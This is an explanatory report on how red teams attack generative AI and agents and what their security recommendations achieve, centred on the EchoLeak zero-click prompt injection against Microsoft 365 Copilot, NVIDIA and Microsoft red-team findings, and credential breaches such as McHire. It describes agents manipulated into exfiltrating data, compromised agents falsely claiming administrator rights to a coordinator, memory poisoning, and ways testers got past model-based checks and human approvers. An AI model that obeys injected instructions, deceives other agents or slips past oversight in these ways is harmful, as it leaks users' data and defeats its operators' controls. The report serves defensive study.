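# What red teams recommend for securing generative AI, and how well the recommendations work

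## How red teams work and how a finding becomes a recommendation

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team may consist of people, programs or both. When the target is a generative AI system, which produces text, images or code, the team tries to extract private data or make the system do something its owner forbids. It then reports what the owner should fix. A finding is a weakness the team has demonstrated, together with its cause and possible effect. Most security recommendations based on findings fall into three groups: controlling who and what can use the system, protecting private data, and training the model to resist attack.

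*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it set up red teams to assess classified systems. Under the official US definition, in the *red team* glossary entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team shows what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders.

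A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that produces a score, which makes it good for comparing two models but bad for following up a lead. A red teamer who gets a partial answer can reword the request and try again, or attack the software around the model instead. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), divides this work into planning, attacking, and reporting with plans for improvement. Nobody can test every way of phrasing a request to a language model, so Japan AISI tells testers to focus on the product's actual risks. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but two weeks of failed attacks are little evidence that the product is secure, because testers can't try everything and a real attacker may have more time.

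Penetration testing is more similar to AI red teaming. Testers with permission look for a way past the security features of an application or network. They typically find an isolated mistake, such as a wrong setting, that can often be fixed with a small code change. An AI red team should look for those mistakes too, since real attackers take the easiest way in, but it also looks for failures that nobody can trace to a line of code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialized branch of cyber red teaming and that each community has been doing half the job. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or agreeing on terms with its owner beforehand. The review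 covers published papers, and practice inside companies may be better.

### An assistant that reads email

When an employee asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, the software fetches them, puts them into a language model's input and displays what the model writes. Fetching documents from a store and placing them in the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many assistants can also search files, open web pages or send replies. A language model with such tools can act as well as write, and is called an AI agent.

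Now an outsider sends the employee a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them when it reads the employee's messages. An attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. The employee is the victim here, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user writes an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules.

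The attack works because applications give a language model its instructions and its data through the same channel (NIST, 2025), so the employee's request and the outsider's text arrive as one run of words. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can defend a database with strict rules about what the typed text may contain. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which describes a real version of the email example, points out that free-form prose does not allow rules that strict.

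EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could lead Copilot to gather internal data and send it to an outside server. The victim did not have to click on anything, only to use Copilot normally. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers. The researchers reported the flaw privately as outsiders, not as a commissioned red team, but the finding went through much the same steps as a red team's would.

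### From scope to severity rating

Before any attack, the red team and the host organization agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may touch, what legal protection it has and which attacker it should imitate. A description of that attacker's abilities and goals is called a threat model. If the rules for the email assistant cover only dishonest employees, for example, the team will spend its time on jailbreaks and never send the message that causes the trouble. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, asks teams in its guidance *AI security testing* to fix their minimum coverage in advance and to list the threats they did not test. It also counts a gap in coverage as a finding.

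The red team then attacks the system, either by hand or with software. Automated red teaming typically has three components, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026): a model that produces attacks, the target, and a model that judges whether each attack worked. Software can produce many attacks, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using human experts as well, because automated tools tend to miss attacks that take several steps or depend on context.

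The judge needs to check what an agent does as well as what it writes. The email assistant may show the employee a flawless summary while the data leaves by another route. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this the main difference between testing a model and testing an agent, because an agent can answer politely, leak data through a tool, and pass any test that examines only its text. So the team needs a record of every tool the agent used and every document it opened. The team also needs to repeat each attack, because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. Japan AISI asks teams to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to run each attack.

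The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Some authors count attacked tasks instead of attempts, which can give a quite different number for the same system. The figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which was counted.

The email example is close to typical for agents that companies have already deployed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of tests on such agents, in which injection through outside content remained the most reliable method of attack.

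After an attack succeeds, the red team has to write it up as a finding that others can use. Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, describes each finding under five headings.

| Part | What it records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product or model under attack | The assistant, with its access to mail and files |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates, hostile or not | An outsider who can send email |
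| Techniques | The methods of attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Weakness | The flaws that let the attack work | The model takes text in a message for an instruction; the assistant can read more than a summary needs |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | Confidential data leaves the company |

The fourth row matters most for recommendations, because a single attack can expose several flaws that need different fixes. EchoLeak got past a detector for injected instructions, a filter on outgoing links and a restriction on which sites the assistant's display could contact. If any of the three had worked, the theft would have failed or at least required a click.

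The team then rates the finding's severity, which depends more on the impact than on the technique. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates an injection that takes another user's data as Critical if the victim does not have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. Membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, rates Moderate at most, even when the data are highly confidential. Extracting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) does not count as a vulnerability. That last rule fits poorly with the experience of Microsoft's own testers. The company reported in 2026 that in many of their highest-impact attacks on agents, the testers first had to get details of the agent's design or abilities, and often they only had to ask for them.

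Severity ratings are judgements, so competent people can rate the same flaw differently. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, which is Critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which is High. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe an attack that works over the network and needs neither special privileges nor any action by the user. A company that repairs only Critical flaws within the month would have repaired EchoLeak in that time under Microsoft's score, but could have left it longer under the database's.

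### From recommendation to retest

A red team's report to the owner can use the scheme in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which sorts results into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. For the email assistant, an immediate mitigation would be to block the route the data left by. A structural change would be to rebuild the assistant so that it never handles a stranger's message and a confidential file in the same step. The owner might accept the risk that a hostile email sometimes spoils a summary. Majumdar and colleagues write that an organization need not fix everything its red team finds, so long as it knows what it is leaving unfixed.

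The people who find a weakness are often not the ones who fix it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams design the fixes. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar division in ordinary cybersecurity, where the red team demonstrates the flaw and makes a fair case for its importance, and the host organization works with the red team on a fix. A recommendation can therefore be correct but leave the hard design work to someone else, as when a red team recommends separating trusted from untrusted text without specifying how.

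EchoLeak took about four months to fix. Aim Security reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was not made public until 11 June. This is a good outcome, but the fix closed only one route for injection, and the general problem remains unsolved. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and they advise owners to assume the model is insecure and build layers of defence around it. One company's fix also does not protect another's product. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

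After the repair, the team attacks again. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a free testing framework that turns a finding into a test engineers can run whenever the product changes. The announcement stresses trying variants of the original attack, since a fix that stops only the exact message in the report is of little use. Because behaviour can vary between runs, a test can require, for example, that an action be safe in at least 80% of them.

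That figure is only an illustration, but it would be a weak standard against a deliberate attacker. If each hostile email fails 80% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who sends the same email five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one through. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or learns from its responses and changes the attack accordingly, should do better.

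The retest also has to measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes, with or without an attack under way, because an assistant can pass every injection test by refusing to open any email. A good result can soon become outdated, since a new model, a new tool or a change in the prompt can bring an old weakness back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that every new release be tested against the whole collection of past attacks and have to pass before it goes out.

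### What each family of recommendation would change

Access control covers two recommendations, authentication and authorization. Authentication checks who or what is making a request, using a password, a security key or, for a program, a cryptographic credential. Authorization determines what an authenticated person or program may do. For the email assistant, authentication keeps strangers from signing in and asking for the employee's mail, but it does nothing about instructions hidden in an email. Reddy and Gujral note that only authenticated users of the organization could query Copilot. The EchoLeak attacker was not one of them, but sent an email that Copilot read while answering a genuine request from an authenticated employee.

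Authorization affects how much damage the attack can do. Under the rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Copilot could read whatever mail and files the employee could read. An assistant that can open only the messages it is summarizing, and cannot send anything to an outside address, exposes far less data and cannot fetch the contract files. The hidden instructions may still cause it to write a false summary, include private details from other messages in the batch, or persuade the employee to do what the assistant cannot.

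Narrower permissions make an assistant less useful, since employees want one that can find things. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot reportedly included an option to keep outside mail out of some answers, which Reddy and Gujral say improves security but reduces function. An organization can keep broad permissions and have a person approve each risky action. But in Microsoft's year of tests, human approval was the safeguard that testers got around most consistently, partly by wearing people down with requests.

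Privacy recommendations depend on where the private data is. Some of it reaches the model during use, in the messages and files the assistant fetches. The owner can keep confidential documents out of the store the assistant searches, or mask names and account numbers before they reach the model. A successful prompt injection can still expose any private data the assistant needs for its work.

If the developer trained the model on company mail, the model may also contain private data from those messages. An attacker could try to determine whether a particular message was in the training data, which is called membership inference, or get the model to reproduce old messages. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals, is the remedy with the strongest theoretical support. NIST notes that its definition limits how well membership inference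 can succeed. However, it protects only training data, so it would not have helped against EchoLeak, where the assistant collected data from the victim's files during the attack.

The third family changes the model. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Here, they would train it on many emails with planted instructions and reward summaries that ignore those instructions. This is the only one of the three that addresses the confusion between data and commands, since narrow permissions only limit the damage it can do. An email that does not resemble the training examples may still fool the model. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions in front of Copilot, but the EchoLeak message got past it by reading like ordinary business correspondence. A detector is a separate program and may fail where a well-trained model would not,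 but an adaptive attacker can keep rewording the message to try to get past either one.

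## What red teams' published reports recommend

Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA have red teams that attack AI products, and both companies have published what those teams keep finding. Most of the resulting advice is about controlling who can use a system, which documents it can open and where it can send data. Even the privacy advice is mostly about controlling access to data. The teams much less often recommend training a model to resist attacks.

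### Old flaws in new products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. Some were models that customers use through a cloud service, and others were assistants, plugins and applications that connect a model to other software.

Only one of the paper's five case studies ends with a repair. In that case, an application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. A flaw in that version let an attacker upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, potentially to internal resources that outsiders can't contact. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment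 with no access to network resources, which limits the damage if the new version has a flaw too.

A conventional penetration tester could have found the weakness behind this attack, which did not exploit the AI model. Bullwinkel and colleagues include it because discussions of AI security often overlook ordinary mistakes, such as credentials left in source code or unchecked input. They also cite outside researchers who inferred users' private conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from encrypted traffic, using the lengths of the small pieces in which the replies arrived. The remedy was to send the replies more securely, since changing the model would not have helped.

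Other attacks combined ordinary weaknesses with weaknesses in the model. In one operation, the red team used prompts in a less widely spoken language to learn about a product's internal functions. It then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it took private user data. The testers wrote these prompts by hand. The product's owner could have stopped the attack at several points without retraining the model, for example by refusing to run the script or by blocking the route used to send the data out.

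The Microsoft team recommends two kinds of defence against prompt injection. The application can clean up outside text before the model reads it, and the developer can train the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which some sources of instructions outrank others. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that these measures reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it. They advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and reveal any private information in the same input. Under that assumption, an email assistant can't safely read a stranger's message alongside a confidential contract unless something other than the model controls where its output goes.

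The pessimism comes partly from theory. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. They therefore advise defenders to aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s and that layers of defence have since largely contained. That comparison may be too hopeful, because programmers can prevent buffer overflows with strict rules that free-form prose does not allow.

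### Model-written code, retrieval stores and live links

NVIDIA's red team had assessed dozens of AI applications by October 2025, when it published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*. Its three main findings are all about the software around the model.

The first is that developers let their software run code the model has written. They often start by using it to draw charts, then extend it to calculations and database queries. Anyone who can influence the model's output, including an outsider using indirect prompt injection, may then be able to run their own code on the server. NVIDIA recommends that the application identify the operation the model's output calls for and match it to a fixed list of functions that programmers have approved in advance. A request for a chart would call the chart function, and the application would ignore any request not on the list.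 If a product must run new code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code can't reach the rest of the system. NVIDIA warns against relying on filters around the function that runs the code, because attackers can hide a command under several layers of obfuscation.

Retrieval stores, which hold the documents that a retrieval-augmented system searches, cause a different problem. The documents are usually copies from somewhere else, such as a shared drive or a company wiki. NVIDIA often finds users who can get information from documents they have no right to see, and it traces this to three causes:

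- The permissions were already wrong in the original source, and copying the documents carried the mistake over.
- The program that copies the documents has a credential that can read too much, so the store does not reproduce the limits on each user.
- The permissions change at the source but the store is slow to catch up. An employee who leaves a project on Monday might still be able to question the assistant about its files on Tuesday.

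Mistakes like these existed before AI assistants, but employees had to find the misfiled document themselves, and now they can just ask the assistant. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) cites attacks on Microsoft Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them exploited weak search permissions and did not need a flaw in the model. NVIDIA recommends reviewing how the user's authority passes to each data source, which can catch the problem early.

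Who can write to the data an assistant searches matters as much as who can read it. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can add text to what it searches, which is how EchoLeak began. NVIDIA admits that this is hard to prevent, since the product is meant to summarize the day's email. It suggests excluding external email from the search or keeping it as a separate source. For shared documents, users could choose whether the assistant searches their own files, their organization's or everything. For subjects such as personnel policy, the owner could keep a small set of authoritative documents that few people can edit.

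These compromises make the assistant a little worse at finding things, as does the option that Microsoft reportedly added to Copilot after EchoLeak. NVIDIA also suggests checking whether retrieved text is relevant to the user's question. That would catch clumsy attacks but would probably miss a message as well disguised as EchoLeak's.

NVIDIA's remaining finding concerns links and images in the model's answers. If the interface displays an image from an outside address, the user's browser contacts that address, and an attacker can make that request carry private data. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA was still finding it more than two years later. It recommends one or more of four measures: loading images only from approved sites, showing the full address of a link before the user opens it, stripping links and formatting from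 the model's output, or, as a last resort, turning off active content. EchoLeak got past defences of this kind, so a company that relies on an approved list needs to check what the approved sites will pass on.

### Controls outside the model

NVIDIA's next report, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026), covers agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they hold credentials and run commands. The red team spent six months testing agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Most of the agents took instructions through a chat service. The team kept finding the same four weaknesses, whatever framework the developers had used: no access control on the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound network connections, and passwords or other secrets stored where the agent could read them.

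Missing access control was the most common problem. Several agents each held one employee's credentials but followed instructions from any authorized user of the internal network. The testers could misuse the agent's access, and often they could collect its credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored anyone not authorized to use them were much harder to attack. NVIDIA therefore recommends a list of permitted users for each agent. It also says that the agent's permissions should match those of the person giving the instruction, so that a junior employee can't gain a manager's access by asking the manager's agent.

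NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, in a separate manager that releases each one only to the process that needs it. If a task requires a credential, the agent should get a token that covers only that task, and the owner should cancel it when the task is done. Developers often put secrets in a program's environment variables instead, which keeps them in memory and off the disk. That is reasonable if only the developers' own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands in the same environment can read them too.

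The report comes closest to measuring whether a recommendation works in its account of network limits. When an agent could contact only the few addresses its task needed, the testers could not open a direct connection to its environment and had to do everything through conversation with the agent. This made their attacks slower and less reliable, because they had to work around output filters and restart sessions when the agent began refusing. They still got the agent to reveal credentials in the chat window by leading it along in small steps, so a company needs to move the secrets as well as limit outbound connections. The report gives no figures for the slowdown or the number of agents, and experiments on permission limits provide better measurements.

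NVIDIA ranks its recommended controls in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users interact with the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox whose settings the agent cannot change.
3. Block outbound connections by default, and allow only those the task requires.
4. Keep secrets out of the agent's environment.
5. Install software packages only from sources the company has validated.
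6. Give the agent only the tools its job requires.
7. Limit permanent storage, and never let the agent write to a place from which another program will later run the contents.
8. Use recent models, which can be harder to manipulate, particularly where one model checks another.

The model comes last because the testers got past defences that depended on one. The defence they met most often was a written instruction for the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. They got around these by inventing a legitimate-sounding reason for a request, by escalating gradually, or by asking for a routine task with a harmful side effect. For example, coding agents routinely install software libraries, so a model that checks for suspicious commands tends to approve the installation, even though the library can run an attacker's code while it installs.

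NVIDIA concludes that controls should be deterministic and should operate outside the model. It says that someone with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of the most advanced models. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer to the same request every time. For example, a network rule that blocks an address will block it even if an attacker has convinced the agent that it is helping an administrator. The rule can still be badly written, and NVIDIA calls such controls highly effective only when they are "properly configured and enforced".

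The order of the list depends on the attacker the team imitated. Access control comes first because NVIDIA's testers were mostly insiders messaging an agent that should have ignored them. Against an attack like EchoLeak, protection has to come from the sandbox, network limits and narrow permissions, so a company whose agents read outside mail might reasonably move those controls up. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the second item, since one of the sandboxes it names is its own product, OpenShell. But it also names Docker and virtual machines, and the advice does not depend on which one a company uses.

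### Agents that trust other agents

Permissions become harder to manage when agents pass work to one another. In April 2025, Microsoft first catalogued the ways agents fail, drawing on its own red teaming, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside practitioners. Its announcement, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), singles out memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a malicious instruction into the notes an agent keeps between tasks. Microsoft recommended requiring outside authentication or validation for every change to memory and giving fewer parts of the system access to it.

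By June 2026 Microsoft had added seven types of failure to the catalogue, based on another twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. Some are attacks through new channels, such as images and hidden text aimed at agents that operate a computer screen, or poisoned descriptions of the tools an agent can use. In others, an attacker redirects the agent's goal while it appears to be doing its task, or plants information early in a session that biases later steps. Memory poisoning, which was already in the first version, turned up often and was frequently combined with indirect prompt injection. After one successful injection, the agent carried the instruction into later sessions by itself.

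Microsoft's advice on identity addresses a failure it calls inter-agent trust escalation. This can happen when a compromised agent tells a coordinating agent, in ordinary language, that it has administrator rights. If the coordinator accepts the claim without checking it, the compromised agent gains powers that nobody gave it. Microsoft recommends that the owner give each agent a cryptographic credential during setup, and that every message between agents include an identity claim the recipient can verify. The coordinator should reject any role that an agent claims without proof, and it should not infer an agent's identity from its place in the workflow.

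Verified identity shows which agent sent a message but not whether an attacker influenced the message, a limit that Microsoft's summary omits. An agent that has read a hostile email still has its genuine credential, so the coordinator would correctly identify the agent and could then carry out the attacker's request. The credential is therefore useful mainly in combination with narrow permissions.

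The 2026 revision also recommends ways to make human approval harder to bypass. The software should split a compound action into its parts before asking for approval, and it should write the request from the actual tool calls, since a compromised agent may describe them misleadingly. Actions that are hard to reverse should need stricter approval. Owners should watch how often the agent asks, because a burst of requests may be an attempt to wear down the approver.

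Microsoft recommends keeping a full inventory of the components that agents load from outside, fixing their versions and checking where each one came from. It cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, whose add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. A tool's description deserves the same scrutiny as its code, since an agent may follow instructions hidden in the description.

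OWASP reached similar conclusions in its list of risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of the ten risks to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. Its example for the first risk, hijacking an agent's goal, is EchoLeak. The third risk is identity and privilege abuse. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the slides for a January 2026 talk, illustrates it with a coding assistant that holds a powerful credential for a company's code repositories. During a handoff, the credential leaks to an agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker can then make a private repository public by asking the weaker agent to do it.

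The slides recommend credentials tied to a particular workflow, with authorization checked continuously instead of once at the start. They also recommend strict limits on tools, approval for individual actions and validation of anything that enters memory. OWASP calls the broader principle "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Besides restricting what the agent can reach, as least privilege does, least agency restricts how much it may decide for itself.

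The agreement between Microsoft and OWASP counts for less because the two are not independent. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's 2025 catalogue, and his colleague Dan Jones both sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also note that Microsoft's catalogue refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents. NVIDIA's findings are a better check because they come from a different company's tests, and they support the same emphasis on permissions.

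### Why few reports recommend training

OWASP's red-teaming guide covers more ground than the company reports because it is meant to tell testers what to examine. It divides the work into the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour in use. The checklists include role-based permissions and authentication, including between services. For privacy, they cover attempts to recover training data or personal information, and how retrieval systems handle permissions on confidential documents. The guide also covers the model's robustness to new kinds of attack. A test can lead to any of several repairs. If a model reveals personal information, for example, OWASP suggests retraining it and strengthening the system's detection of such information.

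| Source | Authentication or access control | Privacy measures | Training for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, January 2025 | Isolation of risky components | Secure transmission; caution about mixing private and untrusted text | Yes: instruction hierarchies and repeated rounds of attack and repair |
| OWASP, red-teaming guide, January 2025 | Tests of logins, roles and permissions | Tests for leaks and extraction of training data | Yes, as one possible response to a finding |
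| Microsoft, April 2025 | Authentication or validation of memory updates | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Read and write permissions on retrieval stores | The same permissions; limits on links and images | No |
| Sotiropoulos, on OWASP's agent list, January 2026 | Workflow-bound credentials and narrow tool permissions | Isolation and encryption of memory | No |
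| NVIDIA, agents, 2026 | Yes, ranked first | Secrets out of reach; outbound network limits | No, but advises using recent models, ranked last |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Cryptographic identity for agents; tiered approvals | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |

None of the Microsoft or NVIDIA accounts recommends differential privacy. Their testers mostly found private data in places the system could look it up, such as documents, memory and credentials, and differential privacy does not help there.

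Red teams probably give little training advice because product red teams often test an application built on somebody else's model, which the application's developers can't retrain. The developers can change the permissions, the network rules and the code around the model. They can also switch to a newer model, as NVIDIA suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial AI systems don't provide the full model access that some research attacks need.

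When a company makes the model itself, its red team's recommendations do include training. Microsoft developed its Phi-3 family of language models through what it calls break-fix cycles, in which testers attack the model, developers repair the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds because a repair can introduce new risks. The developers did this stage of training only in English, but when the team later tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well. The team had not yet established whether this holds for languages with less training data.

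Microsoft's five case studies also suggest that its testers see poor safety training as a real problem. Three of them list insufficient or improper safety training as the weakness: a model that obeyed harmful instructions placed in an image, a model that testers turned into an automated scammer, and a chatbot that might respond badly to someone in distress. In those cases the harm is the model's answer itself, and there may be no permission the owner could remove to prevent it. When the harm is stolen data or an unauthorized action, the owner can often block it outside the model, and the reports generally recommend doing that first.

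### What case reports can establish

A case report can prove, without statistics, that a weakness exists. If testers obtained credentials from a working agent, that agent was vulnerable. A report can also show that a repair is feasible. Microsoft's developers updated and isolated the video component, so other developers know that a working product can accommodate the change.

The reports give much less information about how common the weaknesses are. NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common failure but does not report how many agents it tested or how many failed. Microsoft says attacks on human approval succeed with "very high frequency" but also gives no count. Counts alone would not show how common the weaknesses are, because the tested products are not a random sample. OWASP advises teams to start with systems that handle sensitive data or take important actions, which could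 make the failure rate look too high. Companies with their own AI red teams may also build more carefully than other companies, which could make the rate look too low. It is therefore hard to tell whether the tested products fail more or less often than products in general.

Companies also choose what to publish. They have good reason to withhold weaknesses they haven't fixed, and some reason to prefer findings with a clear solution, especially one they sell. They are unlikely to write a blog post about a recommendation that made a product unusable or that engineers tried and abandoned. The published advice therefore probably makes weaknesses look easier to fix than they are, and readers can't tell from it how many recommendations the product teams carried out.

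The reports also do not show how much a repair helped. Microsoft does not report retesting the video application or comparing it with similar applications that were not repaired. In its guide, OWASP advises mature red teams to track how well repairs work. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's newer manual, the manual pairs each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and turns successful attacks into tests for later versions. If companies published the results of those tests, readers could see whether an old attack still worked after the repair.

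Incident records offer a partial check on expert opinion. OWASP published a new edition of its separate list of risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although recorded incidents were relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity said this was the list's first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He said the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, which rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third.

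That agreement gives some support for putting permissions first, though Zenity backs the project and sells security for agents. The count for prompt injection may be low because attackers have easier methods, such as logging in with stolen credentials, or because victims don't notice attacks like EchoLeak.

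## Breaches and internet scans: evidence on authentication

NVIDIA ranks authentication first among its controls for agents. Three breaches from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on that ranking that doesn't depend on what red teams choose to publish. In each, someone reached the data of an AI service or its customers with the help of a working credential. A stronger login would have stopped only one of them, the break-in at the McHire hiring chatbot. The thefts through the Drift chat agent and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved credentials that programs use, so how much each credential gave access to and how long it lasted mattered more.

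### Logins for people, identities for agents

For people, stronger authentication mostly means adding a second factor, something besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. Someone who guesses or steals the password can't get in with it alone. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines also provide for synced passkeys, cryptographic keys that a user's devices hold in place of a typed password, so there is no password to guess. Some attackers get past a second factor by repeatedly sending approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "yes".

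The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it its user's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern and objects that nobody can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent did something. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates it. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, also asks for a named owner and a record of who approved the agent. Separate identities let a company shut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee it works for, but they don't keep an intruder out.

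### How OAuth lends access

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and use outside tools and data, relies on it. Suppose an employee wants the email assistant to read a work calendar, which a program called an MCP server makes available to agents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification's revision of 28 July, the main steps are these:

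1. The assistant's software contacts the calendar server without a credential. The server refuses, and its reply leads the software to the authorization server, the service that issues credentials. The reply should also name the permissions needed.
2. The software opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. Its request names the calendar server and a scope, meaning the list of things the assistant may do, such as reading events.
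3. The employee logs in there, with a second factor if the company requires one, and consents.
4. The authorization server sends back a code. The software exchanges it for an access token, and proves with a secret from the earlier request that it is the same program that started the process.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. The calendar server checks that the token is still valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.
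6. If the assistant tries something outside its scope, such as deleting an event, the server refuses. The software can then ask for a token with a wider scope.

The assistant never holds the employee's password or a long-lived key, as WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, points out.

Scopes tend to grow, though. When the software requests a new permission, the specification has it request all the earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An assistant that does many jobs may therefore end up with one token that works for all of them. If the calendar server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should be minimal, but the developer who writes it decides what to include.

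### Expiry and revocation

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy of one can use it. An expiry time limits the damage. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that new US guidance sets a maximum lifetime of one hour. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average.

Many developers instead give an agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to use a service. NIST's August post explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and typically gives access to everything the service offers. It often has no expiry date. Mascellino's article links to a report that attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and spent $600,000 in AI credits. A spending limit on the key would have capped the loss even if nobody had noticed the theft.

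With short-lived access tokens alone, users might have to log in every hour. To avoid this, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. A thief who takes the refresh token can often do the same. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key that stays with the program, so a copied token is useless without the key. Even with this kind of protection, NIST's guidelines for human logins still require sessions to end on time.

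Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, works only if the owner notices the theft, knows which credentials exist and can act quickly. Lorica (2026) warns in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that a company can understand an attack perfectly and still lose if its staff need three approvals and a meeting to revoke a credential.

### McHire: a forgotten test account

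Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the site through a test account whose password was "123456". Paradox.ai had abandoned the account in 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025).

Two flaws led to the exposure of 64 million records. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes it to the weak password, but once inside, the researchers also found an internal interface that didn't properly check whether a user was entitled to the record requested. According to SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*, the interface gave access to every applicant's chats. The records also included home addresses and personality tests, according to news reports cited by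 Communications of the ACM.

A second factor would have stopped this login, and so would closing the account when the testing ended, which would have taken almost no effort. Neither step would have fixed the interface's missing authorization check, which let one bad password expose 64 million records. Someone with a genuine account, or with a franchise employee's stolen one, could probably have read the same records.

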